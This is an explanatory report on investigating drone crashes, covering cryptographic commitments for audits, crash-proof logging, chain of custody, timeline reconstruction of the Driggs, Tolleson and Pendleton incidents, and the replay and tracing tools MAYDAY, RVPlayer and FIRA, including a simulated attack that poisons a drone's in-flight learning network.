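A drone company may accept outside checks but refuse to publish its source code or its customers' video. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to check some of its claims anyway. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a sealed document in safe keeping. It combines a file with a secret value, called an opening key, to produce a short string, and publishes the string. If it later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string. The company can't substitute a different file, and the string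 alone reveals nothing about the file.

A plain hash would not hide a short log entry. If the entry can only be "person" or "no person", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. The opening key prevents this guessing. Publishing the code somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, also proves that the file existed by that date.

The next step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. For an emergency landing, the company would make three commitments:

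- A, to the landing software
- B, to the sensor data that the software received
- C, to the landing spot that it chose

A zero-knowledge proof can then show that running A on B produces C. A resident whose roof the drone hit could check that the company had not swapped in a better program after the accident, as long as the company had published commitment A before the flight. The company would not have to release its code or video of the neighbours. A court could still order the company to open all three commitments.

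The proof would still be valid if B came from a faulty sensor or if A was a dangerous program. A company could also commit to a meaningless file, or refuse to reveal the opening key. Kroll and colleagues point out that an observer would then know the company had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing file, much as a US court may when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

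The amount of computing required is probably the main obstacle on a drone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some uses, and their case study is a US visa lottery, which takes far less computing than analysing camera images. But commitments take little computing, so a drone could make them throughout the flight. The company could then produce proofs on the ground for the few decisions that somebody disputes. It would have to store the opening keys away from the aircraft, or a crash could leave it unable to open the commitments.

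### Surviving the impact

None of these methods helps if a fire destroys the data. An airliner's flight recorder must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity (3,400 g) and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Its armour makes the recorder too heavy for most small drones, but a falling drone hits the ground more gently than an airliner.

One of the MK30s that crashed at Pendleton in December 2024 cut power at 66 metres. If its body crumpled by 10 centimetres on impact, the average deceleration, ignoring air resistance, would have been about 660 g (the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance). The peak would be higher, but a memory chip has no moving parts and could well survive. A memory card's connector might break, though, and a damaged lithium battery can burn fiercely. Soldering the memory in place, padding it, and mounting it away from the battery can therefore make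 the record much more likely to survive. A small backup power supply would give the computer time to save its buffer after the main battery fails.

A copy of the record on the ground will survive any crash, and an operator who wants to destroy the evidence has to destroy that copy too. Many drones already send some data to the ground by radio. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari et al., 2026) describes the usual links, which carry the pilot's commands, the drone's status and often video. US rules also require drones to broadcast their identity, position, speed and altitude through Remote ID. Anyone in range with suitable equipment can record these broadcasts, so they could be used to check the operator's own log, but they don't include the reasons for the drone's decisions.

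Radio data is easier to disrupt and forge than data on a card. Sharifi and colleagues explain that an attacker can jam a link or intercept and alter its messages, that many consumer drones send video without encryption, and that Remote ID is poorly secured. A gap in the data could come from jamming, a hill blocking the signal, or the crash itself. Many simple telemetry radios also can't carry even PX4's default log, which produces about 400 kilobits a second.

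A sensible compromise is to keep the full log on the drone's memory card and send down the latest hash, every change of flight mode, and a short summary of each major decision. An auditor can then check the log against the hashes if the card survives, or at least get the order of events from the summaries if it doesn't.

### Who has handled the evidence

After a crash, investigators need a chain of custody, which is a dated account of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. Without one, the other side in a court case can argue that someone changed the log between the crash and the first hash.

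Some public agencies skip even the simplest precautions. In *Drone program compliance* (Zorz, 2026), Nick Donarski of RotorLab, which works with public-safety drone programmes, says these programmes "completely drop the ball" on custody. In his example, an operator flies for half an hour and logs only the flying time. Nobody notes the battery or the emergency call number, or records a checksum (a short code, such as a hash, for verifying a file) when removing the memory card. Six months later, a defence lawyer asks for all the flight and maintenance data connected with an arrest, and the agency finds it scattered across spreadsheets and notebooks. Donarski has a commercial interest in the problem and gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how common it is.

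The first handler should photograph the wreckage, note the time, and avoid switching the drone on. If it is still running, cutting the power erases anything held only in working memory, but leaving it on may let the autopilot overwrite older logs. Once the drone is off, a technician can connect the memory card through a write blocker, a device that allows reading but not writing, and copy all of it, including the space that deleted files once occupied. Autopilots that delete old logs often leave the data in place until something else overwrites it, so a full copy may recover flights that no longer appear in the list of files.

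The technician then hashes the copy, gives the hash to the other parties, seals the original, and works only from the copy. The technician should take the same care with the companion computer, the ground station, the pilot's controller and any data on the company's servers. A hash taken at this stage can reveal only later changes. If the operator had the wreckage for two days first, its staff could have altered the card before anyone hashed it, and only hashes sent out during the flight would reveal the change.

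### Reading a drone without its maker

Investigators sometimes have to work without the maker's help. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times later reported that the drone's software had chosen the final target by itself. Its evidence came from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined this drone and others of its type, according to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026).

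The experts reported that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Its onboard computer was not encrypted, so the experts could view the stored terrain images that the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

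The evidence against a live operator is fairly strong. A drone that only received commands could have been radio-silent, but it would have needed an antenna to receive them by radio. An explosion might have destroyed an antenna, so the drones that failed to explode are especially useful because they were largely intact. Some drones in this war receive commands through a long optical fibre, which needs neither an antenna nor a radio signal. The fibre's reel would normally be visible in the wreckage, and the published accounts don't describe one.

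People can still choose the target of a drone that has no live operator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, people launched the drone towards the gas station, and the software selected only the final aim point. That division matters for deciding who is accountable for the strike and for treaty talks about how much human control a weapon needs.

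The code is direct evidence of the intended types of target, if the experts read it correctly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the system was trained to recognise propane tanks. That helps establish what its makers wanted it to attack, but it doesn't show what the software detected on 6 July.

Why the drone struck where it did remains unexplained. It never reached the gas station's tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below. The reported evidence fits several explanations. The software may have correctly picked out a tank but failed to detect the building in between, or it may have mistaken something on or near the building for a target. The drone may also have been off course because its terrain images were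 out of date, or it may have been too damaged to climb.

To choose between them, investigators would need records from the flight, such as the last camera images, the detections with their confidence scores, and the drone's estimate of its own position. The published accounts mention stored images and code but no such records. Investigators would therefore know roughly what the software was built to do and where the drone ended up, but they would have little evidence about the decisions it made in between.

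The public evidence is also less direct than the headlines suggest. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones of the type, which had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider reports that Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed the model from photographs. This identifies the hardware but not the files on it. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) cautiously describes the deaths as what experts believe to be the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

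Relying on similar drones is reasonable if they carried the same software as the fatal drone. Investigators could check this by comparing hashes of the program and model files. If the fatal drone's files didn't survive or don't match, the other drones' code shows only what drones of this type were generally built to attack.

Custody matters more than usual because one side in the war holds the evidence. The files were not encrypted, so the experts could read them, but someone could also alter them. Ukraine could publish a cryptographic commitment to a full copy of each computer's memory without revealing anything useful to Russia. Years later, a court could open the copies and confirm that nobody had changed them since the commitment was published, though it would still depend on witnesses for what happened to the computers before then.

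## Reconstructing the sequence of decisions in a flight

When a drone's records survive a crash, they usually consist of several files that disagree about the time and sometimes about where the drone was. An auditor has to merge them into one timeline before anyone can usefully argue about causes. The work goes in this order:

1. Gather every source. Besides the flight log, these include video, the companion computer's files, the ground station, the pilot's app, dispatch records, photographs and witness statements.
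2. Put all the times on one clock.
3. Mark the gaps, noting when each one starts and ends and which source is missing.
4. List every mode change and command, with the person or program that issued it.
5. Compare the drone's logged state with sources that don't depend on it.
6. Mark the decision points, where a person or the software could have done something else, and note what information was available at each.

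### One clock for all the records

An autopilot often counts time from power-up. A satellite receiver supplies GPS time, which runs 18 seconds ahead of civil time because it ignores leap seconds. A witness may round to the nearest five minutes. To join two records, an auditor finds an event that appears in both, such as take-off, and calculates the difference between its recorded times. If one of the clocks runs fast or slow, the auditor needs at least two shared events.

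Suppose a drone's log puts take-off at 100.0 seconds and landing at 700.0. An analyst times the drone's video by counting frames, assuming 30 a second, and gets 4.0 seconds for take-off and 603.4 for landing. The video seems 0.6 seconds too short because the camera actually records 29.97 frames a second, a common rate. The correct conversion is

log time = 100 + (video time − 4) × 600 ÷ 599.4

A cyclist comes into view at 503.5 seconds on the video, and the drone starts to swerve at 599.8 seconds in the log. The full conversion puts the cyclist's appearance at 600.0 in the log, after the swerve had begun, so this camera's view of the cyclist can't have triggered it. If the analyst matched only the take-offs, by adding 96 seconds, the cyclist would appear at 599.5, just before the swerve, and the drone would seem to have reacted.

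Some events are too close together to put in order. A log that stores a value ten times a second can misplace a change by up to 0.1 seconds, so the auditor should label events closer together than that "order unknown" in the timeline.

### When the sensors contradict the estimate

An auditor who treats the drone's logged state as the truth may judge a decision against a situation that never existed. Auditors can find errors in the logged state by comparing it with the raw sensor readings in the same log.

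Suppose a drone is hovering at 40 metres when dust drifts through its lidar beam. Within one second, the lidar reading drops from 40 metres to 2 and the estimated height drops to 3, while the barometer, which derives height from air pressure, stays at 40. The drone is still at 40 metres, and the estimate is false. Even a drone that loses all lift falls only 4.9 metres in the first second (½ × 9.8 × 1²), so it can't have descended 37. The accelerometer also shows a steady 9.8 metres per second squared, as it does when propellers hold a drone up, whereas in free fall it would show almost nothing.

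If the software registers a landing while the drone is still in the air and stops the motors, the drone falls and its accelerometer reading drops to nearly zero. On the ground, the accelerometer would read about 9.8 m/s², so a "landed" entry is inconsistent with a reading near zero. The logs of the two MK30s that fell at Pendleton in December 2024 probably contain such a contradiction.

Many estimators also log the difference between each reading and the value they predicted, and ignore readings that differ by more than a set limit. If the lidar's expected error is 0.5 metres and the limit is five times that, or 2.5 metres, a reading 38 metres off is about 15 times the limit. If the estimate followed that reading anyway, the auditor can examine the rule or setting that allowed it.

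The flight log needs to be compared with an independent source. A Remote ID broadcast usually repeats the drone's own position estimate, so a match suggests that nobody altered the log, but not that the logged position was correct. Video, radar and marks on whatever the drone hit are better checks of the position.

### The balloon at Driggs

A collision at Driggs, Idaho, on 10 August 2018 shows what the method can produce when the records are good. A man waiting for a balloon ride was using a DJI Mavic Pro camera drone to film another balloon with three people on board. He was flying the drone partly by hand and partly with Active Track, which moves it to keep a chosen subject in the picture. A separate function braked the drone when its sensors detected an obstacle ahead.

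The NTSB had the flight data from the drone's memory, the video from its card, and logs from the pilot's tablet, which he uploaded to DJI for analysis at the agency's direction. Its 2020 report counts back from the collision:

| Seconds before the collision | What the drone did | What the pilot did |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | Followed the balloon in Active Track at 225 feet | |
| 29 | Turned left, climbed to 270 feet, lost the balloon and hovered | |
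| Between 29 and 20 | Followed again, braked twice for an obstacle and dropped out of Active Track | Switched Active Track back on, then commanded forward flight and a full-throttle climb |
| 20 | Briefly resumed tracking at 310 feet | |
| 4 | Braked for an obstacle and returned control to the pilot | Commanded a full-power climb |
| 0 | Struck the balloon | |
| 7 after | Log was still running, but ended before the drone reached the ground | Full throttle still commanded |

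The pilot said he had lost sight of the drone behind the balloon and climbed to avoid the passengers. The log records the climb command, and in the video the balloon almost fills the picture. The drone could not sense obstacles above it, so it climbed into the part of the balloon that widens above the basket. The NTSB found the pilot's account "in general agreement with the recorded logs and video" and attributed the collision to his decision to fly so close without coordination or the necessary skill.

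The log supports what the pilot said he did, but it can't confirm what he saw or meant to do. The timeline is more useful for finding what else he could have done. With 29 seconds left, the software had lost the balloon and stopped the drone in a hover. The pilot could have backed away then, but he switched the tracking on again.

### The crane at Tolleson

The public record is much thinner for the two MK30s that hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The NTSB opened a case for each drone, WPR26LA001 and WPR26LA002. NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the agency's records, carries both narratives, which give these times:

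| Local time | Event | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at the site | Crane operator |
| About 06:58 | Ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction | Amazon |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up | Crane operator |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone activates; it begins flight checks at 09:41:27 | Track data |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves | Track data |
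| 09:49 | Something hits the crane | Crane operator |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stops, about 150 feet west of the crane | Track data |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves | Track data |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet | Track data |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane | Track data |

Amazon's crews normally scanned from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. An obstacle that went up just after the morning scan could therefore stand for about five hours before the next scan.

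Other accounts of the collision are less exact. Clarke, in *Two Amazon Delivery Drones Collide With Crane*, puts the crane about two miles from the launch site, while the NTSB puts it at 1.25 miles. Clarke also quotes an FAA statement that gives the time only as around 10 a.m. According to Notebookcheck, a witness said the drones clipped the crane's cable. The inspection found paint from the drones on the crane's structure, which suggests they hit the boom, though a drone could have touched both the boom and the cable.

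The height is harder to reconcile. The first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet and that the drones hit it at between 150 and 165 feet. If the drone's recorded height and the crane's height were both exact, the drone would have been just above the top of the crane. To hit the crane at 165 feet, it would have had to descend 35 feet in the last 150 feet of flight. At the MK30's top speed, which the FAA gives as about 67 miles per hour (98 feet a second), the drone would have covered that distance in 1.5 seconds. A freely falling object drops 36 feet in that time.

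A steep last-second dive is therefore barely possible, but an error in one of the heights is more likely. The crane operator was estimating, and the drone's altitude may have been wrong too. The narrative also gives the crane's angle as about 25 degrees. If that was measured from the horizontal, the boom would have to be more than 450 feet long to reach 197.3 feet, but the manufacturer gives this crane's maximum height as 300.6 feet. The angle may have been measured from the vertical, or it may describe only the extension at the tip. An auditor would get the crane's computer records, if it kept any, before concluding that the drone's altimeter was wrong.

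### Whether the drones detected the crane

The published tracks contain times, positions and heights, but nothing from the perception system. The first drone held its course and height until the data stopped. It may have failed to detect the crane, or detected it with too little confidence to act. It may have had no programmed response to a fixed obstacle on that part of the route. It could also have begun to brake or turn in the final 150 feet, which the data don't cover.

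The second track continues past the crane but is just as ambiguous. The drone lost about 145 feet in four seconds. If the collision took away most of its forward speed, it began to descend at the crane and fell. If it kept flying at 98 feet a second, it was still about 230 feet short of the crane when the descent began, which would look like an attempt to avoid the crane. A fall seems more likely, because a drone that hits a crane should slow down, but the narrative doesn't give the moment of impact.

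A detailed accelerometer log would probably show the collision with the crane as a sharp jolt. The auditor would need to look for a command that caused the descent only if the descent started before the jolt. The auditor would also need perception records that show whether the software detected the crane, even if it then dismissed the detection. Investigators downloaded flight data from both drones, so they may already have some of these records.

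In the narratives, the first drone's data "stopped recording", while "contact was lost" with the second. The different wording may be only a matter of style, or it may mean that one track came from the aircraft's memory and the other from a radio link. If the first track came by radio, the onboard file could cover some of the missing 150 feet.

Amazon's public account of the collisions is short. Spokesperson Terrence Clark said the company had finished its own review and was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Shepardson, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, 2025). Amazon nonetheless added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for cranes and other moving obstructions, and resumed deliveries two days after the collisions.

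The statement could be accurate if Amazon never designed the MK30 to avoid a crane in cruising flight. Amazon's description of the aircraft mentions avoiding obstacles during the delivery descent and other aircraft along the way, but not fixed obstacles on the route. An earlier Amazon article did say that its drones could identify a static object in their path, such as a chimney, and change course. In early 2025, Amazon also listed construction cranes among the tools of its MK30 safety tests, but did not describe how it used them. An auditor would need the MK30's written requirements to know whether failing to avoid a crane was a malfunction or a limit of the design.

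Hindsight makes a missed obstacle seem easier to detect than it was. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) argued that the crane "should have been visible to their cameras and sensors". That may be right, but the crane had a 67-foot lattice extension, and if the extension was in use, the estimated impact heights fall within it. A lattice is harder to detect than a solid boom because it is mostly empty space. Engineers can test whether the crane was detectable by running the recorded images through the same detector the drones used.

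The ground crews deserve the same care. The crane had been on the site since 05:30, but it wasn't yet up at 06:58. Unless the crews' instructions told them to look for parked cranes, they may have had no reason to report it then. The timeline should record what the crews could see and what they were told to look for, separately from what everyone learned at 09:49.

Neither case has a published probable cause. NTSB Reports lists both as factual reports, and their narratives match those in a blog post of 24 October 2025, *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025). On 26 November 2026, DroneXL's tracker, *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), still described the collisions as under investigation, and Amazon had not answered DroneXL's question about their status.

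### Releasing the second drone

Even complete logs from both aircraft might not explain why the second one took off. That was a fleet-level decision, which dispatch software or staff on the ground usually make based on the state of the whole operation. The first drone's data had stopped 7 minutes and 22 seconds before that takeoff, on a route that led to the same crane.

The second drone started its flight checks almost 15 minutes before it left. During that time, a person or program may have assigned its route, checked for alerts and approved its departure. The published narrative for NTSB Reports' WPR26LA002 entry doesn't cover that interval, so a reader could easily assume the drone was idle.

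Amazon says that a trained operations team "monitors the path of every flight". If the team was watching the first drone, its display should have shown that something had changed. That doesn't establish that anyone knew about a collision, because a lost signal can also mean a radio fault. The public narratives also don't include the time when the crane operator's news reached Amazon. We would judge the release very differently if the news arrived at 09:52 than if it arrived at 10:05.

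The public record of the drone show that injured a child in Orlando in December 2024 at least includes a reason for one fleet-level decision. After drones began colliding, the pilot in charge let the rest of the show continue. He told the NTSB that this was the safest course, given the steps needed to pause the show and the flight paths of the drones still in the air. Investigators could compare his account with the memory cards they received from about 42 of the affected drones, although another five drones had probably sunk in the lake.

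There were also opportunities to prevent harm before he decided to continue. The drones had risen unevenly at lift-off, and someone had entered an incorrect centre point into the show software, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local report on the agency's later findings. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the NTSB found preventable errors before and during the show. A timeline that began with the first collision would omit the earlier errors.

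At Tolleson, a useful release record would show which person or program approved the departure, the version of the obstacle map, and the time of the last ground scan, which was almost three hours old at departure. It would also list any open alerts and the status of every other drone on an overlapping route. These entries belong in the dispatch system because the second drone may never have received information about the first.

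The record should also include the rule for stopping departures. If the dispatch software had held every flight on a route once a drone there had been silent for 60 seconds, it would have stopped departures at 09:50:03, more than six minutes before the second drone left. Such a rule would also stop flights unnecessarily, because radio links can fail for harmless reasons. At Tolleson's authorised maximum of 469 flights a day, if one flight in 100 had a dropout that long, the rule would stop departures nearly five times a day. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to override them, so the record needs to include every override and the reason for it.

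## Finding the cause by program tracing and replay

A timeline lists what happened before a crash, but most of those events did not contribute to it. If a drone received eight changes to its settings in the week before it crashed, any of them could have caused the crash, not just the latest. To find the cause, an auditor has to work out what would have happened without each change.

As a working definition, a factor caused an accident if replaying the flight reproduces the accident, and replaying it without that factor, with everything else unchanged, does not. Choi and colleagues, who built the replay tool RVPlayer, write these two conditions as "if A then B" and "if not A then not B", where A is the factor and B is the accident.

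Two Amazon MK30 drones fell at Pendleton in December 2024 after a software update reportedly made their lidar mistake rain for the ground. With good enough records, Amazon could replay one of those flights in the same rain with the previous lidar software. If the motors kept running, the update was a cause. Amazon could then replay the flight with the update and with the squat switches that the older MK27 used to detect contact with the ground. If the motors kept running again, removing the switches was also a cause, and neither result would weaken the other.

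The definition needs limits. Switching the drone off before take-off prevents every crash, so Choi and colleagues accept a change only if the drone still flies its mission normally. A change can also prevent a crash but be unrelated to how the trouble began. A parachute might have saved both MK30s, but the lack of one didn't make the lidar misread the rain. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures of AI software agents, gives credit for any change that prevents the failure, and warns that what was changed may not be the failure's earliest cause.

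### Tracing a crash back to the code

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool for finding bugs in an autopilot's control logic, such as a missing limit on a setting. An ordinary flight log records how the drone moved and what commands it received, but not which parts of the program ran, so MAYDAY records that too.

The method relies on how autopilots chain their controllers together. When a drone is to fly east, its position controller compares its current position with the desired one and outputs a desired velocity. A velocity controller compares that with the actual velocity and outputs a desired acceleration, which other controllers turn into a tilt and then into motor commands. Kim and colleagues draw these dependencies as a graph, where each arrow means that one variable affects another. The graph covers movement along three axes and rotation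 about each of them.

MAYDAY then works in five steps:

1. Before the flight, it matches each variable in the graph to a variable in the source code, and each arrow to the instructions that carry a value from one variable to the next.
2. It adds logging to the blocks of code that contain those instructions, about 40% of the blocks in ArduPilot. Each entry carries the number of the current pass through the control loop, so the program's record lines up with the flight log.
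3. After a crash, it searches the flight log backwards for controllers whose actual value drifted away from the desired value and never returned, or whose desired value departed from the mission. It starts from the controller that went wrong earliest.
4. From the kind of gap, it infers how the bad value got in, for example through a sensor reading, a setting or a mission command.
5. It follows that route backwards through the program log and lists the blocks of code involved. A person then reads them to find the bug.

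In one test case, an operator raised a velocity gain (the control parameter for correcting speed errors) after the drone picked up a package. The drone flew straight without trouble, but became unstable after a 90-degree turn and crashed. MAYDAY found that after the turn, the actual velocity diverged from the desired velocity while the actual acceleration still matched the desired acceleration, so the acceleration controller was working properly but receiving bad instructions. MAYDAY then used the program log to trace the problem back through more than 9,000 passes of the control loop to the command that changed the gain. It identified 34 blocks of code, 89 lines in total, where Kim and colleagues found that the program accepted any gain without checking that it was in a safe range.

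In another case, which involved no crash, an operator slowed a survey drone to 15 centimetres a second, below the program's minimum of 20, and the drone then ignored every command to speed up. The code should have checked the requested speed against the minimum, but it checked the current speed setting instead. It therefore accepted the slow speed, then rejected every later request because the current setting was below the minimum. MAYDAY narrowed the search for the bug to 44 lines of code.

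Kim and colleagues tried MAYDAY on ten accidents, each based on a real bug in ArduPilot. Each time, MAYDAY listed between 22 and 137 lines of code that included the bug. It left at most 50 blocks to read in each case, while a search without the graph and the program log left more than 4,000. The researchers chose the bugs and simulated the accidents, so the test doesn't show how MAYDAY would do on a crash that nobody had yet explained.

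Four of the ten bugs, all missing range checks, were still present in later versions of ArduPilot. When Kim and colleagues reported this, the developers answered that adding every such check might make the firmware too large for the memory of some smaller flight controllers.

On a real quadrotor, MAYDAY's extra logging added a delay averaging 3.32% of the time that ArduPilot allows for each task, and no task missed its deadline. Those allowances are generous, though, and the tasks took between 8% and 170% longer than they normally do. A 30-minute flight produced up to 1.3 GB of logs, almost 50 times the volume of ArduPilot's own log in the same test. A drone with a slower processor or more software on board would have less spare capacity for this logging.

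MAYDAY also has to be installed on the drone before the accident, which requires the source code. By the working definition, its result is a strong lead, because MAYDAY shows the route a bad value took through the program but doesn't rerun the flight with the bug fixed to see whether the accident still happens.

### Replaying a flight with one factor changed

The simplest way to replay a flight is to feed the recorded sensor readings back into the autopilot's software. This can reproduce what happened, but it can't show what would have happened with a different setting. The readings combine the effects of the wind and the motors, so they no longer apply once a changed setting makes the motors respond differently.

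RVPlayer separates the two. Engineers first fit a mathematical model of the drone to data from normal flights. During later flights, the model runs alongside the real drone and predicts from the motor commands how its motion should change. RVPlayer treats whatever the model can't explain as a disturbance from outside:

disturbance = measured change in motion − predicted change in motion

Suppose the motors should be accelerating the drone east at 2.0 metres per second squared, but it accelerates at only 1.2. RVPlayer stores the difference, −0.8, as a disturbance, whatever its cause. If a different setting would have made the motors produce 1.5 at that moment, the replayed drone accelerates at 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

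Because the model can recompute predictable motion later, RVPlayer logs in detail only when the drone departs from the prediction. It always records changes to settings, and stores the drone's position, tilt and sensor readings twice a second. Choi and colleagues report that this cut the logging burden by 93.43% compared with simply logging everything, and that MAYDAY's logs took up 40.5 times as much space as RVPlayer's.

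Their main example is the delivery drone whose velocity gain someone raises from 0.6 to 5.7, and which crashes days later. The gain multiplies the velocity error to give a desired acceleration, so the new setting makes every correction 9.5 times as strong. With invented velocity errors, and leaving out the controller's other terms, the effect looks like this:

| Situation | Velocity error | Desired acceleration, gain 0.6 | Desired acceleration, gain 5.7 |
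|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0.05 m/s | 0.03 m/s² | 0.29 m/s² |
| Sharp turn | 5 m/s | 3 m/s² | 28.5 m/s² |

Nobody would notice the difference on a straight route. In the turn, the controller commands a sideways acceleration nearly three times that of gravity, far more than a delivery drone is likely to manage. The drone lurches, overshoots, and gets an equally strong correction the other way. In Choi and colleagues' scenario, a strong gust from the north hits the drone as it turns from north to east, and the drone never recovers.

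They replayed the flight with one factor removed at a time:

| Replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | Crash |
| Without the gain change | Stable |
| Without an unrelated setting change | Crash |
| Without the gust | Stable |

Both the changed gain and the gust are causes, because the drone survives if either is removed. Replay can't rank them, but an auditor would concentrate on the gain because a delivery drone should be able to turn in a strong wind, and this one could with the original gain.

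### Why MAYDAY picks the wrong controller

Choi and colleagues report that MAYDAY identifies the wrong controller in this crash. By its thresholds, every controller is abnormal within a tenth of a second of the turn. MAYDAY points to the position controller, but the altered gain belongs to the velocity controller, since the first controller to react to a gust may not be the one with the bad setting. Even if MAYDAY had identified the velocity controller, investigators would still have had to work out which setting change caused the crash, because that controller had received five others over the same period. RVPlayer can remove each change in turn and test whether the drone still crashes.

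MAYDAY correctly diagnosed a very similar crash in its own tests, with a raised velocity gain and a 90-degree turn. The gust probably explains the different result here. MAYDAY relies on identifying which controller goes wrong first, and a strong gust can disturb them all almost at once.

The two papers also use "root cause" differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to the missing range check in the code, while Choi and colleagues apply it to the command that changed the gain. Both are causes under the working definition, since a sensible range check would have rejected 5.7. The maker needs to know about the missing check, and the operator needs to know who sent the command.

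Trying every combination of suspected causes soon becomes impractical, since even ten setting changes can be left in or taken out in 1,024 ways. RVPlayer searches for the smallest change that prevents the crash using a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of combinations, keeps the most promising and mixes them to produce the next batch. In 12 tests with altered settings, it found the right ones every time. Each test took between 112 and 178 simulated replays and from about half an hour to almost two and a half hours of computing.

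### False readings and missed obstacles

When a faithful replay doesn't end where the drone crashed, Choi and colleagues infer that a sensor was giving false readings, so the log is wrong. They start from the location of the wreck, the one position nobody can dispute. If the last GPS reading matches it, they use the GPS to check the barometer, then both to check the motion sensors, and so on until a sensor disagrees. The method usually put the start of the false readings within about a second of the true time. It fails if too many sensors are wrong. If the GPS and the motion sensors are both false, for example, nothing reliable is left to check the barometer or the compass against.

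This rule could badly mislead someone auditing a drone's perception. Choi and colleagues discuss a drone that hits an obstacle because an attacker has blinded its camera. The drone's records contain no obstacle, so the replay doesn't reproduce the collision, and they classify the case as a sensor attack. But the records would also contain no obstacle if the camera worked and the neural network failed to recognise the obstacle in the picture. An auditor who applied the rule to the crane collisions at Tolleson might conclude that someone had tampered with the drones. An inaccurate simulation could also fail to reproduce a crash, even if every sensor worked correctly.

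### How well RVPlayer has been tested

Choi and colleagues evaluated RVPlayer on 1,194 test instances, but only 48 involved drones or small ground rovers, some real and some simulated. Those 48 comprised 12 altered settings, 23 false sensor readings, 3 faulty safety checks and 10 strong natural disturbances, and RVPlayer identified the cause in all of them. The other 1,146 used recorded journeys of self-driving cars, all with the same general kind of false GPS signal. In 145 of these, the false signal didn't push the car far enough off course to count as an accident.

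One of the faulty safety checks was PX4's test for ground contact, the kind of rule that matters in the Pendleton crashes. The test failed in a gust of wind, and the drone flew away. RVPlayer narrowed the problem to one condition in the test after 48 replays.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the what-if replays can be trusted, because it compared them directly with real flights. Choi and colleagues flew a real drone round a square while changing three settings. On the same day they repeated the route, leaving out different combinations of those changes, and flew each combination five times. RVPlayer's predictions were close to these flights, but the flights were gentle and in a light breeze, and an out-of-control drone is much harder to predict.

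RVPlayer also assumes that investigators can recover the log and know the true crash position, and that nobody has altered the log or taken over the control software.

### When the drone is lost and its network was still learning

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) deals with the case where a missing drone carried a neural network that kept learning in flight, so investigators have only an outdated copy of the network.

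Before the flight, FIRA analyses the compiled firmware, without needing the source code, and graphs the messages that pass between its modules. It adds the neural network to this graph, sorts the network's weights into groups, and ranks the groups by how much they influence each possible output. During the flight, the drone sends down the latest weights from the top-ranked groups, along with selected messages between modules. If the drone is lost, FIRA starts from the first abnormal motor command and works back through the modules that were active just before it. If the network is on that path, investigators load the received weights into their own copy of the network and run an existing detector that looks for signs of tampering.

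In one of the test missions, the network classifies whether the camera can see a landing pad. An attacker places a distinctive marking near genuine pads. The network labels its own training images during flight, and it gradually learns to classify the marking as a pad. The drone then tries to land in the wrong place. FIRA's output shows a path from the camera through the network to the motors, and that the network now classifies some images without a pad as having one.

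Huang and colleagues found that the drone usually needs to send only about 70 of the monitored layer's 960 groups of weights for this to work. They report an average sending time of 1.8 seconds, which seems too short. At 5,760 bytes per group, 70 groups would take about 32 seconds to send at 0.1 megabits a second. If the longer time is right, the copy on the ground might be out of date when a drone crashes soon after a harmful update.

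FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 crashes (95.8%) to the network. The crashes came from four missions, four firmware versions and three radio speeds, so they include only 16 different combinations of mission and firmware. All 48 crashes were simulated.

More seriously, an attacker had corrupted the network in all 48 cases. A program that blamed the network for every crash without looking at any data would have scored 100%. The 95.8% therefore measures how often FIRA recognises a corrupted network, but not how often it would wrongly blame a sound one. To measure that, Huang and colleagues would need crashes caused by wind, flat batteries and failed motors. Some of these should involve a corrupted network that had nothing to do with the crash, since FIRA is most likely to wrongly blame the network in those cases. Georgia Tech (2026), where the researchers work, announced that FIRA "distinguished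 cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues", but the 48 cases don't test this.

In one of the two misses, at the lowest radio speed, FIRA found two corrupted outputs but not the one that led to the crash. In the other, it succeeded with 70 groups of weights and with about 140, but failed with about 100. Huang and colleagues explain that the extra groups behaved normally and masked the signs of tampering in the others. More data can therefore make the result worse, and an investigator with only one result couldn't tell whether this had happened.

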